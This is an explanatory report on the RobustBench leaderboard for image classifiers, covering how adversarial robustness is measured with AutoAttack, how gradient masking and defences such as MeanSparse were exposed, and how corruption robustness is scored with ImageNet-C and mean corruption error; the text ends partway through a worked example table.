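# The RobustBench leaderboard and the models that adapt at test time

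## What RobustBench is and what it ranks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers at the University of Tübingen, EPFL in Lausanne and Princeton University started it in 2020. It ranks classifiers by how often they still label a picture correctly after an attacker has altered its pixels or ordinary damage such as fog, blur or noise has degraded it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered pictures, describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

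The leaderboard ranks static models, whose weights and computation stay the same regardless of the test images. Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled test images to change a trained model or its internal statistics, and the admission rules exclude most models that do this.

### Perturbations and robust accuracy

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. In CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, or 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture's numbers that gives a wrong class the highest score, usually while the picture looks the same to a person.

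RobustBench measures "small" in two ways. The L-infinity (L∞) limit caps the change to any single number. Image files store each channel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the benchmark rescales to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each of the 3,072 numbers by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the 3,072 squared changes. With an L2 limit of 0.5, the attacker can shift every number by about 2.3 steps, or shift one number by 127 steps and leave the rest unchanged.

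The L∞ limit is harder to withstand than the L2 limit. An attacker who changes every pixel value by the full eight steps makes a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 models on the L∞ board had an average robust accuracy of 53.44%, compared with 76.36% for those on the L2 board.

The formal definition comes from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark. Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its correct label and Δ for the set of changes the attacker may make. A change δ succeeds if

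argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y and δ ∈ Δ,

that is, if the highest-scoring class c for the altered image is wrong and the change is one of those allowed. For the limits above, Δ contains every δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, where p is ∞ or 2 and ε is the size of the limit. The set Δ, together with what the attacker knows, makes up the threat model. RobustBench assumes an attacker who knows the model completely. Robust accuracy is then the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change in Δ, so a single successful δ costs the model that image.

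Computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, and exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size. Researchers instead bound the share from above or below. An attack is a search for a successful δ. An image certainly counts against the model if the search succeeds, but a failed search may have missed a δ that works. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

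Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show in the README for the *RobustBench* code that a stronger attack can lower the same model's measured robustness by finding errors that a weaker attack misses. They test a robust model from 2019 on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model labels 46 correctly before any attack, 29 (58%) under a simple gradient-based attack, and 26 (52%) under two stronger attacks run one after the other.

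Certification proves, for a given image, that no δ in Δ can change the label. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an image without a proof may still be safe. This bound is often well below the true figure, particularly for models that were not trained with certification in mind. For that reason, Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds, although they accept verifiably robust models as entries.

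To test models on common corruptions, software adds fog, blur, noise and similar damage to the test images at five levels of severity, without searching for the damage that would fool a particular model. The score is plain accuracy on the damaged images, averaged over all corruption types and severities. RobustBench labels this average "robust accuracy", the same name it gives the worst-case score under adversarial attack, so this report calls it corruption accuracy. The two scores can differ greatly. The CIFAR-10 boards include, as a reference point, an ordinary classifier trained with no defence. It correctly labels 94.78% of clean images and 73.46% of corrupted ones, but 0.00% under attack with either the L∞ or the L2 limit.

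### Where the benchmark came from

Researchers created RobustBench because many defences that had looked strong were broken by later attacks. More than 3,000 papers had been written on adversarial examples, but it was often unclear which of the proposed defences worked. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes much of the problem to poor evaluation. Researchers tuned their attacks badly, or they tested defences that spoil the gradient, the signal most attacks follow, without making the model harder to fool.

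Croce and colleagues describe the weaknesses of earlier attempts to measure robustness. NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, held competitions to find the most robust models in 2017 and 2018, but each had a deadline and could capture only the best defences at the time. DEEPSEC tested many combinations of attack and defence, but Nicholas Carlini objected that it averaged over attacks instead of taking the worst case, tested models against threats they had not been trained for, and used perturbations that were too large. Another leaderboard relied on RayS, an attack that uses only the label a model returns, and tended to overestimate robust accuracy.

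RobustML came closest to RobustBench in purpose. It collected authors' claims about their defences and other people's attempts to break them. But it ran no attacks of its own, so it relied on volunteers to test each defence, and they did not do so often enough to keep the listings up to date.

RobustBench's website names the AutoAttack leaderboard as its starting point and says that only RobustBench still receives updates. The older leaderboard listed how existing defences fared against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. It tested each defence at the perturbation limit used in the defence's original paper. Most L∞ entries for CIFAR-10 faced a limit of 8/255 and some faced 0.031, which is slightly less, according to the copy of the leaderboard's documentation at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. RobustBench uses the same limit for every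 entry on a board.

The RobustBench preprint appeared in October 2020, and NeurIPS published a later version in its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021. The authors planned to run the same strong attack on every model and to add outside evaluations where people offered them. A standard attack is only reliable on models it can handle, so they also restricted which models may enter. One of the three restrictions bars models that run an optimisation loop while predicting.

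### The boards

RobustBench has seven boards, one for each combination of dataset and threat model that it covers, and no overall ranking. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but fall into 100 classes; ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In the table below, the 2021 entry counts come from Croce and colleagues, and the highest scores come from the later tables in the project's README.

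| Dataset | Threat model | Perturbation size | Entries in 2021 | Highest score in the README |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | 63 | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | 18 | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Common corruptions | Severities 1 to 5 | 15 | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 8/255 | 14 | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Common corruptions | Severities 1 to 5 | 4 | 71.08% |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | 6 | 59.68% |
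| ImageNet | Common corruptions | Severities 1 to 5 | 7 | 67.55% |

According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of robustbench*, RobustBench's first stable release covered only CIFAR-10, the second added CIFAR-100, and version 1.0 added ImageNet, all in 2021. The adversarial boards then grew, and by July 2026 Bunzel counted 98 models on the CIFAR-10 L∞ board, 20 on the L2 board, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. Scores also rose. The model that led the CIFAR-10 L∞ board in the 2021 paper, with 66.56%, is eleventh in the README.

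The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, too many for an attack that needs a lot of computation, so the maintainers drew 5,000 at random and use those for every model. Entrants may resize and crop the images however they like, and the limit of 4/255 applies at whatever resolution the model uses. Croce and colleagues treat resizing and cropping as a design choice, like the architecture, though they concede that this choice makes the attacker's search not fully comparable across models.

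Each entry gives the model's clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), its score under the threat model, its architecture and the paper behind it. The entry also shows whether the model was trained on data beyond the standard training set, since extra data gives a clear advantage. By Bunzel's count, about a quarter of the models on the CIFAR-10 L∞ board used extra data.

An adversarial entry can have two robust accuracies, one from AutoAttack and one from the most damaging evaluation anyone has supplied, and the ranking depends on which is used. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack accuracy and puts models that use MeanSparse, a technique that modifies a robust network after training, first on all four adversarial boards. The one on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit scores 75.28%. The README lists that same model second, at 73.10%, and its best MeanSparse entries on the other three boards are also two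 to three points lower and miss first place. The README probably uses the lower of the two accuracies, since Ecosyste.ms records that version 1.1 changed the sorting to take external evaluations into account. Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower number is the better estimate.

### The Model Zoo

The second part of RobustBench is the Model Zoo, a collection of trained networks from the leaderboard that anyone can download. Users can load a network with two lines of Python by giving its name, dataset and threat model. Before the Zoo, even when researchers had released their networks, anyone who wanted to run several side by side had to reconcile small differences in architecture and input scaling. In 2021 the Zoo held more than 80 models, which took up about 24 gigabytes on a cloud storage plan costing two dollars a month.

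Croce and colleagues wanted the Zoo partly as a testbed for new attacks. Researchers had been repeatedly testing their attacks on the same two well-known defences, which risked fitting the attacks to those two. The Zoo has also served research on models that the leaderboard does not admit. Croce and colleagues list the evaluation of test-time defences among its early uses. These defences change the input or the model during prediction and can use a robust network from the Zoo as their base.

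### Submission and upkeep

A model's authors submit it by opening a request on the project's GitHub page. They need a publicly available paper describing the method, a model that satisfies the three restrictions, and the trained weights. They run the RobustBench library's benchmark function, which measures clean accuracy and the score for the chosen threat model and writes both to a file. They fill in the rest of the file by hand, including the robust accuracy reported in their paper. Croce and colleagues give a sample file for a 2020 model, which lists a reported robust accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack robust accuracy of 53.42%.

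The maintainers ask for the weights so that they can repeat the standard evaluation themselves instead of relying on the submitted numbers. Authors who want to keep their weights private can send them by email, and the model appears on the leaderboard but not in the Zoo. The 2021 paper also allows temporary entries without weights, provided the authors have run AutoAttack. The maintainers mark such entries as unverified and may delete them if the weights never arrive. Anyone with a stronger attack can submit a lower score for an existing model through a separate form.

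Activity has slowed since 2024. As of 31 August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the code repository as created on 19 June 2020, with the last upload of changes on 31 March 2025. Version 1.1.1 of the installable package followed on 11 April 2025, according to *recent updates for robustbench* (2025) on PyPI, the main index of Python software. An undated SourcePulse page, *robustbench by RobustBench*, lists the latest change as eleven months old and no new requests in the preceding 30 days. If nothing had changed since March 2025, that check would date from early 2026.

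The best evidence on the rankings is from July 2026, when Bunzel found no model from later than 2024 on the adversarial boards. A newer model may be missing because the rules exclude it or because nobody has added it.

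## How adversarial robustness is scored

RobustBench scores models on its adversarial leaderboards with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in 2020 so that nobody would have to tune the attacks for each new defence. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

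### Projected gradient descent

Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular gradient-based attack when Croce and Hein wrote. PGD works with a loss, a number that grows as the model gets closer to a wrong answer. Write L(x) for the loss on an image x. The gradient ∇L(x) gives, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number increased. PGD repeats the update

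x_new = P(x + η ∇L(x)),

where η is the step size and P, the projection, returns the image to the nearest one that the threat model allows. Despite its name, the attack climbs: it looks for the allowed image with the highest loss.

Under the L∞ limit, the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it moves every pixel value up or down by η. The projection then clips each value to within 8/255 of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Under the L2 limit, the attack scales the gradient to length 1 before each step, and the projection shortens the total change if its length exceeds 0.5.

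Standard PGD uses a fixed step size, which heavily affects the result. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on several robust models, with seven step sizes ranging from a hundredth of the perturbation limit to twice the limit. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not lead to better attacks. An attack with many iterations can therefore still be a weak test of a defence.

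### The automatic step size

Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), leaves the user only the number of iterations to choose, and AutoAttack sets that to 100. The step size starts at twice the perturbation limit, which is enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each update also keeps some of the previous movement:

u = P(x + η ∇L(x))

x_new = P(x + 0.75 (u − x) + 0.25 (x − x_previous))

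At certain checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack goes back to the best image it has found and continues from there.

The checkpoints get closer together as the attack proceeds. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. On CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit, the step size starts at 16/255 and reaches 1/255 after four halvings.

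Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum (movement carried over from earlier steps). With the cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. The average difference was small. APGD left 54.00% of images correctly classified, compared with 54.84% for the version of PGD that most often did best. APGD's main benefit is reliability, because the best step size for PGD varied from model to model and APGD doesn't require choosing one.

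### The two losses

APGD runs once with the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice in both training and attacks. Write z_i for the model's score for class i and y for the correct class. The model turns its scores into probabilities p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), and the loss is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j).

Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇z_i.

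This gradient disappears when the model is extremely confident. If p_y is almost 1, every other probability is almost 0, and so is each term in the formula. A model can reach that state without being any harder to fool. For example, if a three-class model gives scores of 10, 8 and 4, with the correct class first, the correct class has a probability of about 0.88 and the attack has a gradient to follow. Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't change the label the model gives any image, but it lowers the runner-up's probability to about e^(−200). That is too small for the computer's usual number format, so the computer stores it as zero, and the gradient becomes exactly zero.

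Gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks fail without making the model more robust. Croce and Hein found it in a CIFAR-10 model from 2019. Nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and the PGD attack had little effect. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its predicted labels, made the same attack work much better.

AutoAttack's answer is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Sort the scores from highest to lowest as z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) and so on. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR loss ("logits" is another word for the scores), is

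DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and dividing by the denominator cancels the scale. In the example, DLR is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4), or about −0.33, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change it. The loss is between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image. It reaches 0 when another class's logit equals the correct class's, and becomes positive once the model picks a wrong class.

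Carlini and Wagner's older loss uses only the numerator of DLR, so it still depends on the scale of the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests on individual models, it did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2).

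The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. With the old denominator, the loss would then equal −1 whatever the scores were, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. AutoAttack runs this version of APGD once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet, where checking more would take too much computation. Even so, the targeted attack beat the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

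### FAB and Square Attack

The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), searches for the smallest change that gives the image a wrong label, whereas APGD searches for any successful change within the limit. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and uses the gradients of the scores to calculate how to reach it. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is within the limit. AutoAttack again tries nine target classes, with 100 iterations for each. The original FAB considered the boundary with every other class at each iteration, which was impractical for a dataset with 1,000 classes.

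Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps a change if the model's scores move closer to a mistake. In AutoAttack, it is limited to 5,000 queries per image, where a query is one run of the model on a version of that image. Researchers call Square Attack a black-box attack because it needs none of the model's internal details. The other three attacks in AutoAttack are white-box attacks.

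### Why the attacks run in sequence

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 defences. Every figure after the first column is the percentage of images the model still classifies correctly. The 2018 model uses adversarial training, meaning it learned from images that an attack altered during training. The k-winners-take-all model keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

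| Defence | Clean | Original paper | All four | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 |
| Neural level sets (2019) | 81.30 | 43.17 | 40.22 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 |
| Alternative to cross-entropy training (2020) | 93.52 | 31.40 | 0.00 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 |
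| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 79.28 | 52.40 | 18.50 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 |

Any one of these attacks can fail badly. The cross-entropy attack left the third model with 89.48% accuracy, while two other attacks reduced it to zero. FAB failed on every image for the k-winners-take-all model. Targeted DLR was the most dependable across all 49 non-random models in the study, always less than 12 points behind the best attack. The largest shortfall was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB.

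AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image against the model if any of them succeeds, as the definition of robust accuracy requires. Even attacks with similar success rates break different images. On the 2018 model, accuracy is 44.28% under the best single attack and 44.04% under all four together, a difference of 24 images out of 10,000.

One successful attack is enough to count an image as a failure, so RobustBench saves computation by running the attacks in order and giving each one only the images that survived the earlier ones. An image that fails under the cross-entropy attack needs at most 100 iterations, while one that survives every attack goes through 1,900 iterations of the white-box attacks and then 5,000 queries.

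The 50-image example in the README of Croce and colleagues shows the arithmetic, with only two of the attacks and one run of each:

| Stage | Images attacked | Images broken | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | – | – | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 46 | 19 | 27 of 50 | 54% |
| APGD, DLR | 27 | 1 | 26 of 50 | 52% |

The four images that the model mislabels at the start stay in the total, so the percentages are always out of 50. The DLR attack broke only one of the 27 images it received, but the cross-entropy attack had already removed the easier ones, so the low count doesn't mean DLR is the weaker attack. On the full test set of 10,000 images, the same model still classifies 59.53% of images correctly under all four attacks. The gap between the two results is not surprising, because each image in the small sample counts for two percentage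 points.

In the 2020 study, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of the 49 models. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and required far more computation.

### The reliability flag

Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for their k-winners-take-all model. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, which was still an overestimate. After AutoAttack's three white-box attacks, its Square Attack lowered the accuracy by more than 10 further points.

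That pattern is suspicious because a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading. In this model, a tiny change to the image can alter which activations are among the largest, which makes the output jump. An attacker can therefore learn little from the gradient at one point about how the output changes nearby.

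Croce and colleagues responded with a simple adaptive attack, one designed for this particular defence. They ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack, which runs after the white-box attacks, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 further points (20 images on CIFAR-10). The leaderboard marks the affected entries as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers try further attacks on them and invite others to do the same. When the paper came out in 2021, only Xiao and colleagues' model had the mark. Many older entries read "Unknown" in the column for this mark.

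The warning depends on Square Attack finding what the gradient-based attacks missed. If all four attacks miss the same weakness, there is no warning.

### External evaluations and MeanSparse

For this reason, RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks. Its website ranks models by "best known robust accuracy", the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation.

A model's best known accuracy is usually the same as its AutoAttack accuracy. On 2 April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 L∞ board, and 16 of them had a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack accuracy. For 12 of those 16, the difference was less than 0.4 points. Several of these small reductions came from the models' own authors, who had added an attack called MultiTargeted to AutoAttack.

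The other four differences range from about 2 to 11 points, and all four models contain an unusual component. One is the k-winners-take-all model. Another is an existing robust network with an added block that solves a differential equation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%, compared with 66.56% for the original network. The modified network's accuracy fell to 64.20% when evaluators also attacked the original network and tested it on the resulting images.

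The remaining two use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that inserts an operator to remove small deviations of each internal feature from its average value. The idea is that these deviations contribute little to correct labels but carry much of an attacker's perturbation. It seemed to work under AutoAttack, where the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

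An operator that removes small deviations also blocks the gradient. If a feature stays at its average whatever small change the attacker makes, the gradient through that feature is zero. Evaluators got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real operator to compute the model's output, but replaces it with a simple substitute when computing the gradient. With this change, the two versions of APGD lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network. The same thing happened with the other MeanSparse model on this board and with the one that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100:

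| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse helps, but they do not prove that it does harm, since all the figures are upper bounds and the modified networks faced an extra attack. The MeanSparse entries also do not appear to have the reliability flag, which is more worrying for the benchmark, because it meant someone had to suspect the operator and write an attack for it. Most entries on the board show no result from any attack other than AutoAttack, so when an entry's two figures are equal, it may only mean that nobody has tried another attack. AutoAttack is even less dependable for defences that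 adapt during prediction, which is one reason the rules exclude them.

### Current standings and what raised them

In April 2026, a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues still led the CIFAR-10 L∞ board with 73.71%. The CIFAR-100 leader, with 42.66%, came from the 2023 paper *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. For ImageNet, the README by Croce and colleagues lists MIMIR first, with 59.68%. MIMIR uses Swin-L, a large transformer network, while both CIFAR leaders are WideResNets, an older design.

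The best models still use adversarial training, as they did in 2018. The amount of training data and the size of the networks have changed most since then. The table shows some of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the number of layers and the second is how many times wider they are than in the basic design.

| Year | Network | Data beyond the CIFAR-10 training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
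|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Extra real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

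The two rows for 2020 come from the same paper and use the same architecture, so comparing them gives a fairly clean measure of the effect of extra images. The added images raised robust accuracy by almost 9 points and clean accuracy by almost 6. Synthetic images, made by image generators, later did even better. Their quality seems to matter as well as their number, since the 2023 model beat the 2021 one with half as many images from a better generator. The two papers may differ in other ways, though.

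A 2021 paper shows the effect of network size by comparing four networks trained with the same one million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 56.66% for the smallest, a PreActResNet-18, 60.73% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 64.20% for a WideResNet-70-16. The largest, a WideResNet-106-16, reached 64.58%, a gain of only 0.38 percentage points over the WideResNet-70-16.

The leaderboard's "extra data" column does not count synthetic images. The 2024 leader has a cross in that column although it used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set. Readers who want to compare training methods on equal terms have to check the note under each entry.

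### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust models tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary models do. Bunzel measured this loss for all 186 robust models on the four adversarial boards by subtracting an ordinary model's clean accuracy from the robust model's. The size of the loss depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. Bunzel used several, including the best published classifier for each dataset and a model whose architecture was the same as the robust model's or closely related to it.

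| Board | Best ordinary model | Average loss against the best ordinary model | The same, for the ten most robust models | Average loss against a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 99.50% | 12.01 points | 5.85 points | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 99.50% | 7.71 points | 5.70 points | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 96.08% | 29.47 points | 21.21 points | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 91.00% | 17.88 points | 13.06 points | 8.52 points |

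The matched comparison better measures the loss caused by robust training itself, because the best ordinary classifiers often use newer and stronger architectures. But it is less certain, because Bunzel could find an exact match for only 90 models and used a related architecture for 94 others. With exact matches alone, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points, and the losses on the two CIFAR-10 leaderboards rise slightly.

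The leading CIFAR-10 model's shortfall in clean accuracy also depends on which model it is compared with. Its clean accuracy of 93.68% is 5.82 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, but only 1.10 points below that of the undefended model RobustBench lists for comparison. The 1.10-point gap makes the leading model look better than it should, since the undefended model is a smaller network.

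Robust models lose less clean accuracy than they used to. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models on the L∞ board averaged 84.56% clean accuracy in 2020 and 91.42% in 2024. On ImageNet, the average rose from 60.25% to 77.35% over the same years. Some recent entries combine a robust network with an ordinary one. One of these hybrids has the smallest loss on the CIFAR-10 L∞ board, 4.27 points compared with the best ordinary classifier. More data and larger networks have improved both clean and robust accuracy, but no robust model matches the clean accuracy of the best ordinary ones.

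### Higher results that the leaderboard does not list

At least two papers report higher figures than the leaders. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) introduced AdvXL, which reduces the compute needed for adversarial training on very large networks and datasets. Training on DataComp-1B, which has roughly a billion images, raised the ImageNet record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points for the L∞ limit, to about 71%. The network is a standard vision transformer, which the admission rules don't obviously exclude, but it is not in the README's ImageNet table. If the figure holds up under RobustBench's own evaluation, the official leader is more than 11 points behind the best known result.

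The other result is harder to compare. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, changed how Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network chooses a label. The usual final layer multiplies the image's features by a set of weights for each class. Wang's version picks the class whose typical example is closest to those features. It builds these typical examples partly from averages over the training data and partly from the other images in the test batch. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

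The method can label an image differently depending on which other images arrive with it, whereas AutoAttack assumes that a model treats each image separately. The method also assigns images to classes in an all-or-nothing way that obstructs gradients. Wang recognised the problem and designed a separate test, which attacks two smoother substitutes for the model, tries the resulting images on the real model, and then runs Square Attack. The original network scored 74.1% on this test, 0.4 points above its RobustBench figure, so the test was slightly weaker than AutoAttack on a model that both can evaluate. Given what happened to MeanSparse, a 2.3-point gain from a new component should not count as a record until other researchers have attacked the model.

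### A narrow test

A high score on these leaderboards means that a model resists small changes, within one set limit, to the images in one dataset. Croce and colleagues accept that this kind of robustness is necessary but not sufficient, and they warn that good results on the benchmark do not guarantee that a model is safe to use in the real world. An attacker might rotate an image, shift its colours or stick a printed patch on an object. Each change can alter pixel values by far more than 8/255 and still leave the picture easy for a person to recognise.

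Models that resist small changes to an image do not always resist other kinds of corruption. In the README, Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the heaviest level of fog. The ordinary model labelled 74.4% correctly, while three models trained for L∞ robustness labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, and the maintainers note that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruption types.

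The RobustBench paper defends the benchmark by arguing that robustness to small changes is useful beyond security. It cites work in which this robustness produced features that transfer better to new tasks, made models easier to interpret, or improved resistance to kinds of perturbation not seen in training. It also argues that a limited test with reliable results is more useful than a broad one that overestimates many defences. The first argument gives researchers a reason to care about the scores, but it does not show whether a model will withstand a real attacker.

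The 2021 RobustBench paper names several threat models as possible additions, including adversarial patches, changes to only a few pixels, and combinations of several limits. The README lists no leaderboards for any of these.

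## How robustness to common corruptions is scored

Corruption accuracy is exact rather than an upper bound, because every model is tested on the same corrupted images. It depends on which corruptions the test set contains and how the benchmark averages over them.

### The corrupted datasets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the design in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption and applied each at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet test images. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, has 75 corrupted versions of every image, or 3.75 million images in total. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain the same corruptions of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and the 10,000 in CIFAR-100.

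| Family | Types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Dim light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, a frosted window, a camera in motion |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Poor lighting, local stretching, enlargement, file compression |

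The damage ranges from barely visible to severe. It also varies at random where possible, so each image in the fog set has its own pattern of fog. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, which adds slight compression damage to every image on top of its main corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise researchers to use these files rather than regenerate the damage, so that all models are tested on identical images.

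The test is meant to measure how a model copes with damage it was not trained on, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 types and supply four others, such as speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for tuning. Overlap between training and test damage can greatly inflate a score. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software toolkit for robust vision models, reports that a network trained partly on photographs repainted in the style of artworks scored 59.37% on a test set of such pictures, while no model trained without them scored above 24.84%. In a milder case, a model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C board was trained with Gaussian noise, one of the 15 test types, and scores 85.04%.

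### Average accuracy and mean corruption error

Write A_(c,s) for a model's accuracy on corruption type c at severity s. RobustBench's score is the plain average over all 75 combinations:

corruption accuracy = (1/75) Σ_c Σ_s A_(c,s).

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy across corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Equal weights are a rough substitute, since frosted glass is surely rarer than a change in daylight. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues also publish results for each corruption type and severity, so readers can apply their own weights.

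Many papers report mean corruption error, or mCE, instead. It starts from the error rate E_(c,s) = 1 − A_(c,s) and compares it with the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE_c = Σ_s E_(c,s) / Σ_s E_(c,s)^AlexNet

mCE = (1/15) Σ_c CE_c.

A lower score is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a worse model can score higher. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides an object, for example, while a change in brightness seldom does. This gives extra weight to mistakes on corruptions that AlexNet handled well.

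The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose there were only two corruption types with one severity each, and the error rates were as follows:

| | Error on brightness | Error on noise | Average accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 90% | 35% | 100% |
| Model A | 10% | 70% | 60% | 51.4% |
| Model B | 24% | 50% | 63% | 57.8% |

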